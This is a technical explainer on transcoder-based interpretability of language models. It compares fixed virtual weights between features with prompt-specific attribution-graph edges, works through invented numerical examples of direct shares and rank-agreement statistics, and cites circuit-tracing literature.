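# How well dataset-wide feature connections predict prompt-specific attributions

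## The two quantities being compared

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computation produces its behavior. Work on language models often begins by splitting that computation into features, which are learned units that are each active on only a few tokens of text and often correspond to something a person can name, such as Polish surnames or two-digit numbers. Researchers can measure the connection between two features in two ways. The first uses only the trained weights, so it gives the same number for every input. The second measures how much one feature contributed to the other on a single prompt, so it changes with the prompt. The weight-based number takes little compute and, if it is reliable, describes the model in general, while the prompt-based number describes in detail what happened on one prompt. It is not obvious how well the first predicts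 the second, and the answer depends on how transformers combine information.

### The residual stream

A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, cuts text into tokens and maps each token to a vector called its embedding. A stack of layers then updates the vector at every token position. Each layer has an attention sublayer, which moves information between positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer, which works on each position separately. Each sublayer adds its output to the existing vector, so at any depth the vector at a position is the token's embedding plus everything that earlier sublayers added there. Researchers call this sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by a matrix to get its logits, one score for each token that could come next.

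Because the stream is a sum of earlier outputs, any linear function of it splits into one term per output. For example, if a later component takes the dot product of the stream with some vector, the result equals the sum of that vector's dot products with each earlier output. Attribution between features relies almost entirely on this property.

An attention sublayer contains several heads. To compute its output at a position, each head multiplies the residual stream at that position and each earlier one by its output-value (OV) matrix, scales each result by an attention weight, and adds them up. The OV matrix is fixed after training, but the attention weights, which together form the attention pattern, depend on the prompt.

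The MLP is hard to analyze because its neurons tend to respond to many unrelated things and because it is nonlinear, so the effect of one part of its input depends on the rest. An earlier tool, the sparse autoencoder, finds readable features on either side of an MLP but does not replace the MLP itself. The derivative of a later feature with respect to an earlier one therefore still depends on the MLP's nonlinearity and varies with the input.

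### Transcoders and virtual weights

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, avoided this by replacing the MLP with a transcoder, a wide, sparsely active network that takes the same input as an MLP sublayer and learns to reproduce its output. Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector, which reads from the residual stream, and a decoder vector, which writes to it. The feature's activation is the dot product of the encoder vector with the MLP's input, plus a learned constant, with negative results set to zero. The transcoder's output is the sum of all the decoder vectors, each multiplied by its feature's activation, plus another learned constant. Training minimises the squared difference from the true MLP output plus a penalty on the activations that keeps most features at zero on most tokens. A transcoder that replaces a single layer's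 MLP is called a per-layer transcoder.

Take a source feature $s$ in one layer and a target feature $t$ in a later layer, both at the same token position. While $t$ is active, its activation is (apart from the constant) the dot product of its encoder vector $e_t$ with the residual stream. The stream includes the output of the MLP in the source's layer. If the transcoder approximates that MLP well, one can substitute the transcoder's output, which is itself a sum over features, and the part that belongs to $s$ is

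$$a_s \,(d_s \cdot e_t)$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $d_s$ its decoder vector. Dunefsky and colleagues call the activation the input-dependent term and the dot product the input-invariant term. This factorization is what separates transcoders from sparse autoencoders for the present purpose. The dot product is the virtual weight between the two features, $V_{st}$. It is virtual in that the model has no such parameter: the features connect only through the stream they share.

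The same kind of product gives fixed weights at both ends of the network. A token's embedding times a feature's encoder vector gives the weight from token to feature, and the feature's decoder vector times the matrix that produces the logits gives the weight from feature to output token. For one first-layer feature of GPT2-small, Dunefsky and colleagues found that the tokens with the highest weights were oglu, owsky, zyk, chenko and kowski, which suggested a feature for European surnames, mostly Polish ones.

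Their argument for such weights uses a similar case. Suppose an intervention on one prompt shows that a Polish-surname feature caused a later feature to fire. A researcher still cannot tell whether an English-surname feature would have had the same effect, or whether the Polish-surname feature sometimes fires when the later feature does not. A fixed weight at least applies to all prompts.

*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) applies the factorization to image models. Its transcoders keep only the *k* largest activations, so the formula holds only for a target already among those *k*. The formula identifies the sources of the target's activation but doesn't account for the competition with other features that determined whether the target was kept.

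*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to cross-layer transcoders. A cross-layer feature still reads the stream at one layer, but it has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of that layer and of every later layer. Each MLP's reconstructed output is the sum of what all features at that layer and earlier layers write to it. This can shorten chains. On a prompt about Copenhagen, per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features at layer 1.

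The virtual weight now has to include several decoders. If the source reads at layer $\ell_s$ and the target at layer $\ell_t$, then

$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1} d_s^{(\ell)}\Big)\cdot e_t$$

where $d_s^{(\ell)}$ is the source's decoder vector for layer $\ell$. The sum stops one layer short of the target because a feature reads the stream before its own layer's MLP has written anything. Whatever the source writes at layer $\ell_t$ or later comes too late to affect $t$.

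As an invented example, suppose the source feature reads at layer 3 and the target feature at layer 6, so the source's decoders for layers 3, 4 and 5 contribute to the virtual weight. If their dot products with the target's encoder are 0.20, 0.10 and −0.05, the virtual weight is 0.25 on every prompt. Through this connection, the source contributes 2.0 to the target on a prompt where its activation is 8, 0.5 where its activation is 2, and nothing where it is inactive. A per-layer transcoder would have only the layer-3 product, so the virtual weight would be 0.20.

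### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph records the direct contributions between features on one prompt, usually to explain the model's choice of one next token. Ameisen and colleagues build it from a "local replacement model". They run the original model on the prompt and replace its MLPs with the transcoder's features. The transcoder never reproduces the MLP outputs perfectly, so they add the difference back as a constant at each layer and position. They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalization denominators at their values on that prompt. A normalization denominator is a measure of the stream's size, and the transformer divides the stream by it before passing it to a sublayer.

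Freezing the attention weights and normalization denominators makes the remaining computation linear. An attention weight normally depends on the stream, but once it is a constant, a head's output is a constant times a fixed matrix times the stream. Normalization becomes linear too, because it now divides by a constant instead of a quantity that depends on the stream. The transcoder has already replaced the MLP's nonlinearity, leaving only each feature's own activation function. Attribution stops before that function, at the feature's pre-activation, which is its value before the function is applied.

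The graph has four kinds of node. Features that are active on the prompt form the bulk of it, and there are also nodes for the prompt's token embeddings, for the reconstruction errors, and for the output logits. Error nodes send contributions forward but receive none, since a constant has no causes inside the graph. An edge from source feature $s$ to target $t$ has the value

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1} \big(d_s^{(\ell)}\big)^{\top} J_\ell \; e_t$$

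which is the prompt attribution. The new ingredient is $J_\ell$, the Jacobian: a matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change to the stream at the source's position and layer $\ell$ would spread to the target's position and layer, with all the frozen parts held constant. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses the same sum over layers, and *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes a software library for cross-layer transcoders, compresses the score to a decoder vector, a Jacobian and an encoder vector.

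Ameisen and colleagues expand the Jacobian into a sum over every route from source to target. At each step, a route either stays in the residual stream, which changes nothing, or passes through an attention head, which multiplies by that head's OV matrix and its attention weight on this prompt. One route never enters a head. It exists only when source and target are at the same token position, and the Jacobian along it is the identity matrix, so it contributes $a_s V_{st}$ to the edge. The virtual weight $V_{st}$ is therefore one factor of one term in the edge, and the terms for all other routes include attention weights.

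When a target reads from the residual stream after normalization, the frozen normalization denominator also rescales every contribution to it. This doesn't change how sources rank for a single target on a single prompt, because they all share the same divisor. But the divisor changes across prompts, so the same activation and virtual weight can give contributions of different sizes.

A researcher can get all the edges into one target from a single backward pass through the frozen model. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source implementation that handles models of up to 14 billion parameters, and they stress that the edge values are exact, whereas older gradient methods gave estimates. The values are exact only for the effects they cover. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that they leave out any effect a feature has on the attention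 patterns, so they account for the information a head moved but not for why the head attended where it did.

Published graphs are also heavily pruned. A short prompt can produce millions of edges, and the default settings in *Circuit Tracing* cut the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and edges by a factor of about 500. A connection missing from a published graph may therefore have been small rather than zero, which matters when comparing graphs to fixed weights.

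### What the fixed weight could predict

The virtual weight is one factor of the prompt attribution. It is the same on every prompt, so it cannot predict how the attribution between a given pair of features varies across prompts. It does determine the sign of the part that stays in the residual stream, because activations are never negative. A source with a positive virtual weight can only push its target up along that route. In the invented example, a further −0.6 through attention heads on the first prompt would reduce the edge from 2.0 to 1.4, and −3 would make it negative.

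The virtual weight matters more when comparing many pairs on one prompt. If the active sources all had similar activations and attention added little, sorting the connections by virtual weight would give nearly the same order as sorting them by attribution. Neither condition has to hold, and how nearly they hold is an empirical question.

Virtual weights also cover far more feature pairs than attributions do. The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for an 18-layer research model has 10 million features, of which 88 are active on an average token. That makes tens of trillions of possible virtual weights, but fewer than 4,000 pairs of features that could interact at one position through the residual stream. If two features never fire together, a large virtual weight between them has no edge to predict. Such weights are a kind of interference weight, and Olah, Turner and Conerly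 (2025) report in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that they studied attribution graphs mainly to avoid interference weights.

Researchers still hope to read the fixed weights directly. *Circuit Insights* (2025) credits transcoders with supporting both prompt-specific graphs and global maps drawn from weights. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a 2026 note, starts from the goal of reading a network like a computer program, with a description that holds in every context. However, a global map is informative about a model's behaviour only to the extent that its large entries correspond to large contributions on real text.

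### One name for two quantities

The literature uses "virtual weight" both for a fixed quantity and for one that depends on the prompt. *Circuit Tracing* uses it in both senses. In its section on global weights, the term means the fixed product $V_{st}$. In its section on attribution graphs, "(virtual) weight" means everything in the edge formula except the source's activation, a quantity that includes the prompt's attention pattern.

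At least one later paper keeps only the prompt-specific sense. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) defines the virtual weight as the derivative of the target's pre-activation with respect to the source's activation, and computes it as the product of the decoder, a frozen Jacobian and the encoder. The Jacobian comes from one forward pass on one input, so the same pair of features will generally have different virtual weights on different prompts. In the 2026 note on the tiny language model, virtual weights are instead fixed products of trained matrices. Some of these products include an attention head's OV matrix, but they leave out the attention weight until the model runs on a prompt. Because the transformer has no normalization, no divisor rescales these virtual weights.

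If "virtual weight" means the derivative, an edge equals activation times virtual weight by definition, so a perfect match between the two sides isn't evidence of anything. The equality becomes a testable claim about the model when the term means the fixed product, and it is false wherever attention carries part of the contribution. It therefore makes sense to use "virtual weight" only for the fixed product and to call the other quantity the derivative.

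## Splitting a prompt attribution into its parts

An edge in an attribution graph can combine a residual-direct contribution, which is the source's activation times a fixed weight, with an attention-direct contribution, which also depends on the prompt's attention pattern. To measure how much of a target's input comes through the fixed weights, a researcher has to list every input to the target and sort the inputs by route. Their sum is exact on the prompt, although this is a weaker result than it sounds.

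### Everything that enters the target

Take one target feature $t$ at one token position. Its pre-activation is

$$h_t = B_t + \frac{1}{n_t}\Big(E_t + \sum_{s\in P} a_s V_{st} + \sum_{s} a_s U_{st} + \sum_k Q_{kt}\Big)$$

where $n_t$ is the frozen normalization denominator at the point where the target reads the residual stream. Some models also subtract the stream's mean and multiply by learned gains. Both steps are linear and the same on every prompt, so one can fold them into the target's encoder vector. The other symbols are as follows.

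- $B_t$ is the bias. It includes the target's own encoder bias and whatever the model's other learned constants, such as the decoder biases of earlier transcoders, add to the target's input. *DifFRACT* (2026), which adapts circuit tracing to diffusion models, collects these constants into one "effective bias".
- $E_t$ is the contribution of the token embeddings, by any route.
- $a_s V_{st}$ is a residual-direct contribution. The set $P$ contains the active features in earlier layers at the target's own position.
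- $a_s U_{st}$ is an attention-direct contribution, where $U_{st}$ is the effect of one unit of the source's activation along all routes that pass through at least one attention head. This sum covers active features at the target's position and at every earlier one.
- $Q_{kt}$ is the contribution of error node $k$, by any route.

A source at the target's own position can appear in both feature sums, because a head can attend to the current token.

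For a route through a single head, $U_{st}$ is the attention weight times a fixed number. Dunefsky and colleagues get that number by multiplying the target's encoder vector by the transpose of the head's OV matrix, then taking the dot product of the result with the source's decoder vector. The vector from the first step works like a new encoder vector at the head's input. The head normalizes its own input too, so its frozen denominator also divides the contribution.

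To compute these parts, a researcher runs the model on the prompt and stores the activations, attention patterns, denominators and transcoder errors. The residual-direct contribution of each same-position source is its activation times its virtual weight, divided by $n_t$. A backward pass from the target through the frozen model gives the complete edges, and subtracting the residual-direct part of an edge leaves the attention-direct part. If the source is at an earlier position, the whole edge is attention-direct. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) isolates single attention components in a similar way, by subtracting the effect of every path that avoids the component from the total effect of one feature on another.

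The same procedure works for an output logit if the token's unembedding vector (its column in the matrix that produces the logits) replaces the encoder vector. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* first subtracts the average unembedding vector, so that an edge measures how much a source raises this token's logit relative to the average logit.

### Indirect paths

The sum has no term for indirect paths, in which a source affects the target by changing a third feature between them. The third feature's contribution already includes that effect. Suppose feature A contributes 2.0 directly to the target. Feature B has an activation of 1 and a virtual weight of 1.5 to the same target, so it contributes 1.5. If A supplies 0.8 of B's activation, then 1.2 of B's contribution traces back to A, and switching A off would lower the target by 3.2. The sum still lists 2.0 for A and 1.5 for B, because listing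 3.2 for A would count the 1.2 twice.

The backward pass excludes indirect paths by treating every feature's activation as a constant, so no gradient flows through one feature to an earlier one. Dunefsky and colleagues do follow longer paths, and their algorithm records the path beginnings it has already processed so that it doesn't add the same attribution twice.

### Why the sum is exact, and what that leaves open

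The sum is exact because the frozen model is linear between features and the error nodes add back whatever the transcoder missed. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) likewise claims that OV matrices and transcoders form a strictly linear graph on a given input. In the basic method of Dunefsky and colleagues, the sum is exact only if the transcoder makes no error, and they note that adding error nodes removes this condition.

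*One Nonlinearity Left*, an undated blog post, tests the identity numerically on a toy cross-layer transcoder with 8 layers and 96 features per layer. The largest gap between a pre-activation and the sum of its incoming edges was about $10^{-15}$, which is rounding error. The toy model has no attention, so the test covers only the residual-direct and embedding terms.

The parts would still add up to exactly $h_t$ if the transcoder's trained weights were replaced with random ones, because the errors would grow to make up the difference. An exact sum therefore shows that the decomposition was computed correctly, but it is not evidence that the features are good.

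The virtual weights alone are not enough to calculate an attribution on a particular prompt. That also requires running the model to find which sources were active and how strongly, where the heads attended, how large the denominator was, and what the transcoder missed. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, claims only that the transcoder's weights give part of the direct attribution along the residual stream.

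The match also holds only for the original activations on the prompt, so an exact attribution can still be a poor guide to what happens when an upstream feature changes. When one layer-1 feature was suppressed in the toy model, the graph's predictions of the resulting changes had a normalized squared error of 0.006 one layer later and 0.37 two layers later. Freezing the normalization denominators removed the one-layer error but only reduced the two-layer error to 0.35. The blog post attributes most of the remaining error to features that crossed their activation thresholds, about 20 of the 96 in each layer.

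### Net and absolute direct share

The direct share is the fraction of a target's input from features and errors that is residual-direct. The denominator includes errors because they represent MLP output that a better transcoder would have assigned to features. It leaves out the bias and the embeddings because the question is about connections between features.

There are two ways to compute it. Let $r_i$, $u_j$ and $q_k$ be the individual residual-direct, attention-direct and error contributions, all after division by $n_t$. Then

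$$D_{\text{net}} = \frac{\sum r_i}{\sum r_i + \sum u_j + \sum q_k} \qquad D_{\text{abs}} = \frac{\sum |r_i|}{\sum |r_i| + \sum |u_j| + \sum |q_k|}$$

In the net share, contributions of opposite sign cancel before the division. In the absolute share, they all count by size.

In an invented example, a target has three active sources at its own position (A, B and C), one source at an earlier token (D) and one error node. The bias and embeddings contribute zero and the normalization denominator is 1.

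| Source | Calculation | Contribution | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 × 0.5 | 2.0 | residual-direct |
| B | 1 × 1.5 | 1.5 | residual-direct |
| C | 6 × (−0.2) | −1.2 | residual-direct |
| D | 5 × 0.4 × 0.75 | 1.5 | attention-direct |
| Error node | | 0.7 | error |

For D, the activation is 5, the attention weight is 0.4 and the fixed weight through the head is 0.75. The contributions sum to 4.5, the target's pre-activation, and the residual-direct ones sum to 2.3, so the net direct share is 51%. The absolute values of the residual-direct contributions sum to 4.7, out of 6.9 for all contributions, so the absolute direct share is 68%.

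The difference comes from C. Its −1.2 cancels part of what A and B contribute, so residual-direct contributions with a total magnitude of 4.7 have a net effect of only 2.3, while D and the error node are both positive and don't cancel. Cancellation elsewhere can raise the net share instead. If D's weight through the head were −0.75, the residual-direct contributions would still sum to 2.3, but the target would receive only 1.5 in total, and the net share would be 153%. If D's weight were unchanged and C's were −0.7, the residual-direct contributions would sum to −0.7 out of a total of 1.5, and the net share would be −47%. The absolute share, which always lies between 0 and 100%, would be 68% in the first case and 78% in the second.

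A paper should report the net share when explaining why a target had a particular value on a particular prompt, since this share divides up that actual value. The net share becomes hard to interpret when large contributions cancel and the total is close to zero. It is also a poor quantity to average over many targets, because a few near-zero totals can dominate the mean. It is safer to sum the residual-direct contributions and the totals separately across targets, then divide the first sum by the second. The absolute share suits comparisons across targets, layers or models, because it measures how much of the contribution to a feature comes through a given route, whether or not it cancels. When the two shares differ by much, a paper should report both, because the gap measures cancellation.

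Earlier work also uses absolute values. To measure a node's influence, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale each target's incoming edges to sum to 1. Information Flow Routes, an older attribution method that *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) includes in a comparison, also passes absolute amounts backward through the residual stream. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative, which would give a direct share of 61% in the example. For this target, "direct share" could therefore mean 51%, 61% or 68% unless the definition is given.

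Unlike the net share, the absolute share depends on how finely one divides the input. The 0.7 from the error node might be the sum of 2.0 from the error at one layer and −1.3 from the error at another. Counting those separately raises the total absolute input from 6.9 to 9.5 and lowers the absolute direct share from 68% to 49%, although the model hasn't changed. The net share stays at 51%. Papers that report absolute shares should therefore define what counts as one contribution. Counting each graph node once is a natural choice, except that a same-position feature needs separate entries for its residual-direct and attention-direct parts. A saved attribution graph is not enough to compute either share, because it stores only the whole edge, not these two parts.

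Leaving out the embeddings can also mislead, especially in early layers, where they may supply most of a target's input. If the embeddings added 9 to the example target, the net direct share would still be 51%, but the residual-direct contributions would make up only 17% of the pre-activation. It helps to state the size of the omitted part alongside the share.

A high direct share means that virtual weights, together with the activations, could account for most of the target's input. But neither share measures how well virtual weights alone predict attributions. In the example, B has the largest virtual weight, but A contributes more because A's activation is four times as high.

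### Checks on the computation

The parts, including the bias, should add up to the pre-activation that the encoder computes from the stored stream. It's important to compute that value separately, because if the bias is defined as whatever is left over, the parts always add up. A mismatch well above rounding error usually means that a term is missing, such as the decoder biases or the position embeddings. The attention sublayer in the target's own layer is also easy to miss. In GPT-2, the MLP reads the stream after that sublayer has written to it, so the sublayer's heads contribute to the target. In the Pythia models, as Dunefsky and colleagues note, attention and the MLP run in parallel on the same input, so the heads in the target's layer don't contribute. A mismatch can also come from using the pre-activation formula as printed in *Circuit Tracing*, which sums the derivatives $w_{s\to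 t}$ when it should sum the edges $a_s w_{s\to t}$.

Omitting the normalization denominator is harder to notice, because the denominator divides every contribution from the stream equally and so cancels out of both shares. The shares become wrong when someone multiplies activations by virtual weights by hand but takes the other contributions from a backward pass that already includes the denominator. If the denominator in the example were 4, the correct net share would still be 51%, but dividing only D and the error by 4 would give 81%. The sum check would reveal the error, since the parts would add up to 2.85 instead of 1.125. It is also possible to divide twice. The code in *One Nonlinearity Left* includes the frozen normalization scale in its virtual weight, so that weight depends on the prompt and needs no further division.

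The sum check cannot detect a residual-direct contribution wrongly assigned to a source at another position. Any decoder vector has a dot product with any encoder vector, so code that doesn't compare positions will still produce a number. Suppose the dot product of D's decoder with the target's encoder is 0.3. The faulty code records 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 as residual-direct, subtracts it from D's edge of 1.5, and records an attention-direct contribution of zero. The parts still sum to 4.5, but the net direct share rises from 51% to 84%.

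A second backward pass that treats the outputs of all attention sublayers as constants reveals the mistake. The gradient can then reach a source only through the residual stream, so sources at other positions should get exactly zero, and each source at the target's position should get its activation times its virtual weight, divided by $n_t$.

### Published figures

Searches turned up no published figure for the direct share, either net or absolute. Ameisen and colleagues do not appear to report the average size of an edge's residual-direct and attention-direct parts.

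The closest widely used measure is the completeness score. By the definition in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), one finds the share of each node's input that features and embeddings supply, as opposed to errors, then averages these shares, with more weight on the nodes that affect the target logit most. One cross-layer graph in *Circuit Tracing* scores 0.80, so errors supply about a fifth of the weighted input. The other four fifths combine embeddings, residual-direct contributions and attention-direct contributions, so the score is at best a rough upper bound on how much the virtual weights contribute.

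*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* comes closer on the attention side because its subtraction method separates what attention carries between features. But its summary figures are the numbers of heads and token-position pairs needed to reach 90% of the cumulative attribution. These measure how widely the effect is spread across attention components, not how much of a target's input attention supplies. A target could need very few heads whether attention supplied a tenth of its input or nearly all of it.

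## Measuring rank agreement

Measuring rank agreement tests whether the connections that look important from the weights alone are also important on a particular prompt. A researcher ranks the same connections by a global score and by their attributions on the prompt, then compares the two rankings. The result depends on the global score, the connections included and the statistic used to compare the rankings, and changing any of these can reverse a conclusion.

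Rank agreement also depends on whether "attribution" means the residual-direct contribution or the whole edge, because attention affects only the order of whole edges. Whole edges also don't match global scores one to one, since two features can have several edges on one prompt, one for each pair of token positions, but only one global score.

### The global score

The simplest score is the raw virtual weight. It is computed without data, so the test prompts can't influence it. But it doesn't account for how often or how strongly the source feature fires, so interference weights can rank near the top.

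*Circuit Insights* assumes that a fixed connection is meaningful only if it is much larger than the others. Its weight-based method computes the virtual weights from all features in one earlier layer to the target, then keeps those with a z-score above 3, meaning more than three standard deviations above the mean. For connections between tokens and features, the threshold is 4 in GPT-2 and 4.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. Converting the weights in one such list to z-scores does not change their order, so it cannot improve rank agreement within that list. It can change the order across layers or targets, where it corrects for differences in the typical size of the weights. The threshold mainly selects a set of connections rather than ranking them, and some of those selected may be noise. Out of 16,000 normally distributed weights, about 22 would pass a threshold of 3 by chance.

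Two other scores multiply the virtual weight by activation statistics from a large sample of text. Ameisen and colleagues define the expected residual attribution (ERA) from source $s$ to target $t$ as

$$\text{ERA}_{st} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_t>0)\,a_s\big]\,V_{st}$$

where the expectation is an average over all tokens in the sample, and $\mathbf{1}(a_t>0)$ equals 1 on tokens where the target is active and 0 elsewhere. Apart from normalization, ERA is the source's average residual-direct contribution, counted only where the target is active. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* credits this score to Dunefsky and colleagues. The target-weighted version, TWERA, was new in *Circuit Tracing*:

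$$\text{TWERA}_{st} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\,a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{st}$$

The fraction is the source's average activation, with each token weighted by the target's activation. Ameisen and colleagues prefer this weighting because weak activations often respond to a mix of unrelated things.

ERA and TWERA can rank the same sources differently. Suppose a target fires on two tokens out of 100, with activation 1 on the first and 9 on the second. One source has activation 8 on the first token, another has activation 4 on the second, and both have a virtual weight of 0.5. Their ERAs are 0.04 and 0.02, but their TWERAs are 0.4 and 1.8, so the order reverses. ERA is also low for all connections into a rarely active target, because it averages over every token. TWERA corrects for this by dividing by the target's mean activation. This correction affects rankings that mix targets, but not the order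 of sources for a single target.

Both scores describe only the residual-direct part of an edge and measure effects inside the model. Fisher effectiveness, a later score, instead estimates a weight's effect on the output distribution.

Regression can score connections without using the virtual weight. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) predict the activations of later features from those of earlier ones over many inputs. A penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients sets most of them to zero, and the rest form the circuit. Their experiments use features from sparse autoencoders, not transcoders. The method gives one circuit per task, which Yin and colleagues call complementary to prompt-level attribution graphs. They aim to recover which components influence which others, rather than the causal effect of each edge. They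 checked accuracy against known circuits in 16 synthetic cases and one real task, so it remains unknown how well the coefficients would rank prompt attributions.

On transcoder features, regression would favour sources whose activity predicts the target's activity, whether or not the virtual weight between them is large. If another feature nearly always fires alongside the true cause, the regression may attribute the effect to either one.

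### The set of pairs

For a single target, the largest set of sources includes every feature in every earlier layer. Since nearly all of them are inactive on any one prompt, a comparison over this set mostly tests whether the score separates active sources from inactive ones. ERA and TWERA have an advantage on this test because they include information about which features fire together. The test is reasonable for someone reading a global map, who doesn't know in advance which features will be active. But it is a poor measure of how well a score orders the sources that did contribute.

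A researcher can instead drop pairs of features that never fire together in a sample of text. Ameisen and colleagues collected the statistics for such a filter on 1,000 features, sampled equally across layers, using about 150 million tokens. They caution that a sample of this size may miss tokens on which a connection matters, so the pairs that remain depend on how much text the researcher samples. The filter can also remove inhibitory connections, because their negative weights keep the target off whenever the source is on.

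A related option is to keep only features that are active in a narrow domain. For two-digit addition, Ameisen and colleagues required a feature to be active on at least 10 of 10,000 prompts. Their interactive map of the 18-layer model covers 2,931 features. Both filters make raw weight a better predictor by removing large weights with no corresponding edge. A ranking by raw weight after such a filter depends on activation data, so a paper shouldn't describe it as a result for weights alone.

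Keeping only sources that are active on the prompt makes the comparison stricter. A co-activation score then can't improve the measured agreement by predicting which sources are inactive. It helps only if a source's usual strength is similar to its strength on this prompt.

Many published graphs contain only the edges that survive pruning, and the pruning criteria differ. The default settings in *Circuit Tracing* keep the nodes that carry about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that carry about 98% of what remains. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* uses 80% for features and 95% for edges, while Yang and colleagues drop every edge whose absolute attribution falls below a cutoff. On one acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues got a graph of 236 nodes with a node threshold of 95%, but only 55 nodes with 80% and 27 with 70%.

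Pruning also distorts the comparison because it selects pairs by the quantity that the score should predict. The smaller a source's virtual weight, the larger its activation must be to pass a cutoff on attribution. Among the surviving pairs, weight and activation therefore tend to be negatively correlated even if they are unrelated in the full set, which can make raw weights look like worse predictors than they are. Pruning by influence on the output also makes selection depend on the target, since it may remove an edge whose target had little effect on the predicted token.

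Rank agreement also depends on how the pairs are grouped. Residual-direct contributions from one source to several targets in the same layer, at the same position, share a source activation and a normalization denominator, so the raw weights order them perfectly by construction. ERA can order them incorrectly because its activation statistic differs from target to target. For several sources contributing to one target, the raw weights are not guaranteed to give the correct order. A correlation over all edges in a graph mixes the two comparisons, so it is better to compute agreement for each target separately and then average.

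### The statistic

Spearman's correlation compares two complete orders. It is the ordinary correlation coefficient computed on ranks, with tied items sharing their average rank. If there are no ties, it equals

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs and $d_i$ is the difference between pair $i$'s two ranks. A value of 1 means identical orders, −1 means reversed orders, and unrelated orders give values near 0.

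Spearman's correlation gives the bottom of a list as much weight as the top, which makes it misleading when most sources are inactive. Suppose four of 100 sources are active, and the co-activation score is zero for the other 96 because they never fire with the target. If the score ranks the four active sources in exactly the reverse order, the correlation is −1 over those four but still 0.999 over all 100.

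Top-*k* overlap is the fraction of the *k* largest attributions that are also among the *k* highest scores. It suits a researcher who plans to inspect only a few connections, but it depends on the choice of *k* and should be compared with chance. A random order of $n$ sources gives an expected overlap of $k/n$, which is negligible for a small *k* and thousands of sources but 50% for the top two of four. The overlap also counts every omission equally, whether the omitted source has the largest attribution or the *k*-th largest.

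Olah and colleagues ran into a similar problem in a toy model. They compared four scores (raw weight, expected attribution, target-weighted attribution and how often a connection is in use) by how well each identified weights whose removal raised the loss by more than 0.0001. They first measured recall, the fraction of such weights that a score identifies. Because they considered missing an important weight much worse than missing a marginal one, they then replaced recall with the summed loss effect of the identified weights. The scores looked much more promising by this measure, although they describe the results as very preliminary. The equivalent measure for prompt attributions is the share of the total absolute attribution that comes from the top *k* connections.

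Sign agreement is the fraction of pairs in which the score and the attribution have the same sign. Residual-direct contributions from active sources always share the virtual weight's sign, so this statistic is informative only for whole edges. It also cannot distinguish raw weights from ERA or TWERA, because both multiply the weight by a non-negative number.

This guaranteed agreement can inflate Spearman's correlation when the ranking uses signed values. For example, suppose six sources have virtual weights 1, 2, 3, −3, −2 and −1 and residual-direct contributions 3, 2, 1, −1, −2 and −3. The largest weights in absolute value make the smallest contributions, so the correlation between absolute values is −1. The correlation between signed values is 0.54, because both lists rank every positive connection above every negative one. Absolute values are better for measuring agreement about which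 connections matter most.

### A worked example

The table compares five sources at the target's own position, with no contribution through attention and a normalization denominator of 1. The average activations come from tokens where the target is active. ERA also includes the fraction of tokens on which the target is active, but the table omits it because it is the same for all five sources.

| Source | Virtual weight | Activation on the prompt | Attribution | Average activation | Relative ERA |
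|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 4 | 2.0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 10 | 1.0 | 5 | 0.5 |

The sources rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 by virtual weight and 5, 3, 1, 4, 2 by attribution. The squared rank differences are 16, 1, 4, 0 and 9, which sum to 30, so Spearman's correlation is 1 − 180/120 = −0.5. The next table gives the correlations for other scores and sets of sources. Its last column applies an attribution cutoff of 0.65, which leaves sources 2, 3 and 5.

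| Score | All five sources | Four active sources | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual weight | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| ERA | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Average activation alone | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

ERA leads the raw weight by 1.2 over all five sources, but by only 0.4 over the four active ones. Two thirds of the 1.2 lead came from source 1, which contributed nothing on this prompt. The raw weight ranks that source first, while ERA ranks it last because it almost never fires with the target. Counting inactive sources therefore favours co-activation scores. In a real transcoder, with thousands of inactive sources for every active one, this effect can dominate the result.

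Among all five sources, sources 1 and 2 have the two largest virtual weights and supply 16% of the total attribution. Sources 3 and 2 have the two highest ERA scores and supply 63%, close to the 70% from the best possible pair. When source 1 is excluded, both scores rank sources 2 and 3 highest, so ERA has no advantage in top-two overlap even though its Spearman correlation is higher.

Five sources are far too few to draw conclusions about a model. Real graphs have many more edges, but the edges on one prompt are not independent observations, because a source's activation affects all its outgoing edges. A confidence interval should therefore reflect variation between prompts and not just the number of edges.

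### Co-activation without the weight

In this example, the average activation alone, without the virtual weight, agrees with the attributions better than ERA does on both the full set and the active set. Multiplying by the virtual weight therefore made the prediction worse, but a researcher who reported only ERA's 0.7 might conclude that fixed connections predict attributions well.

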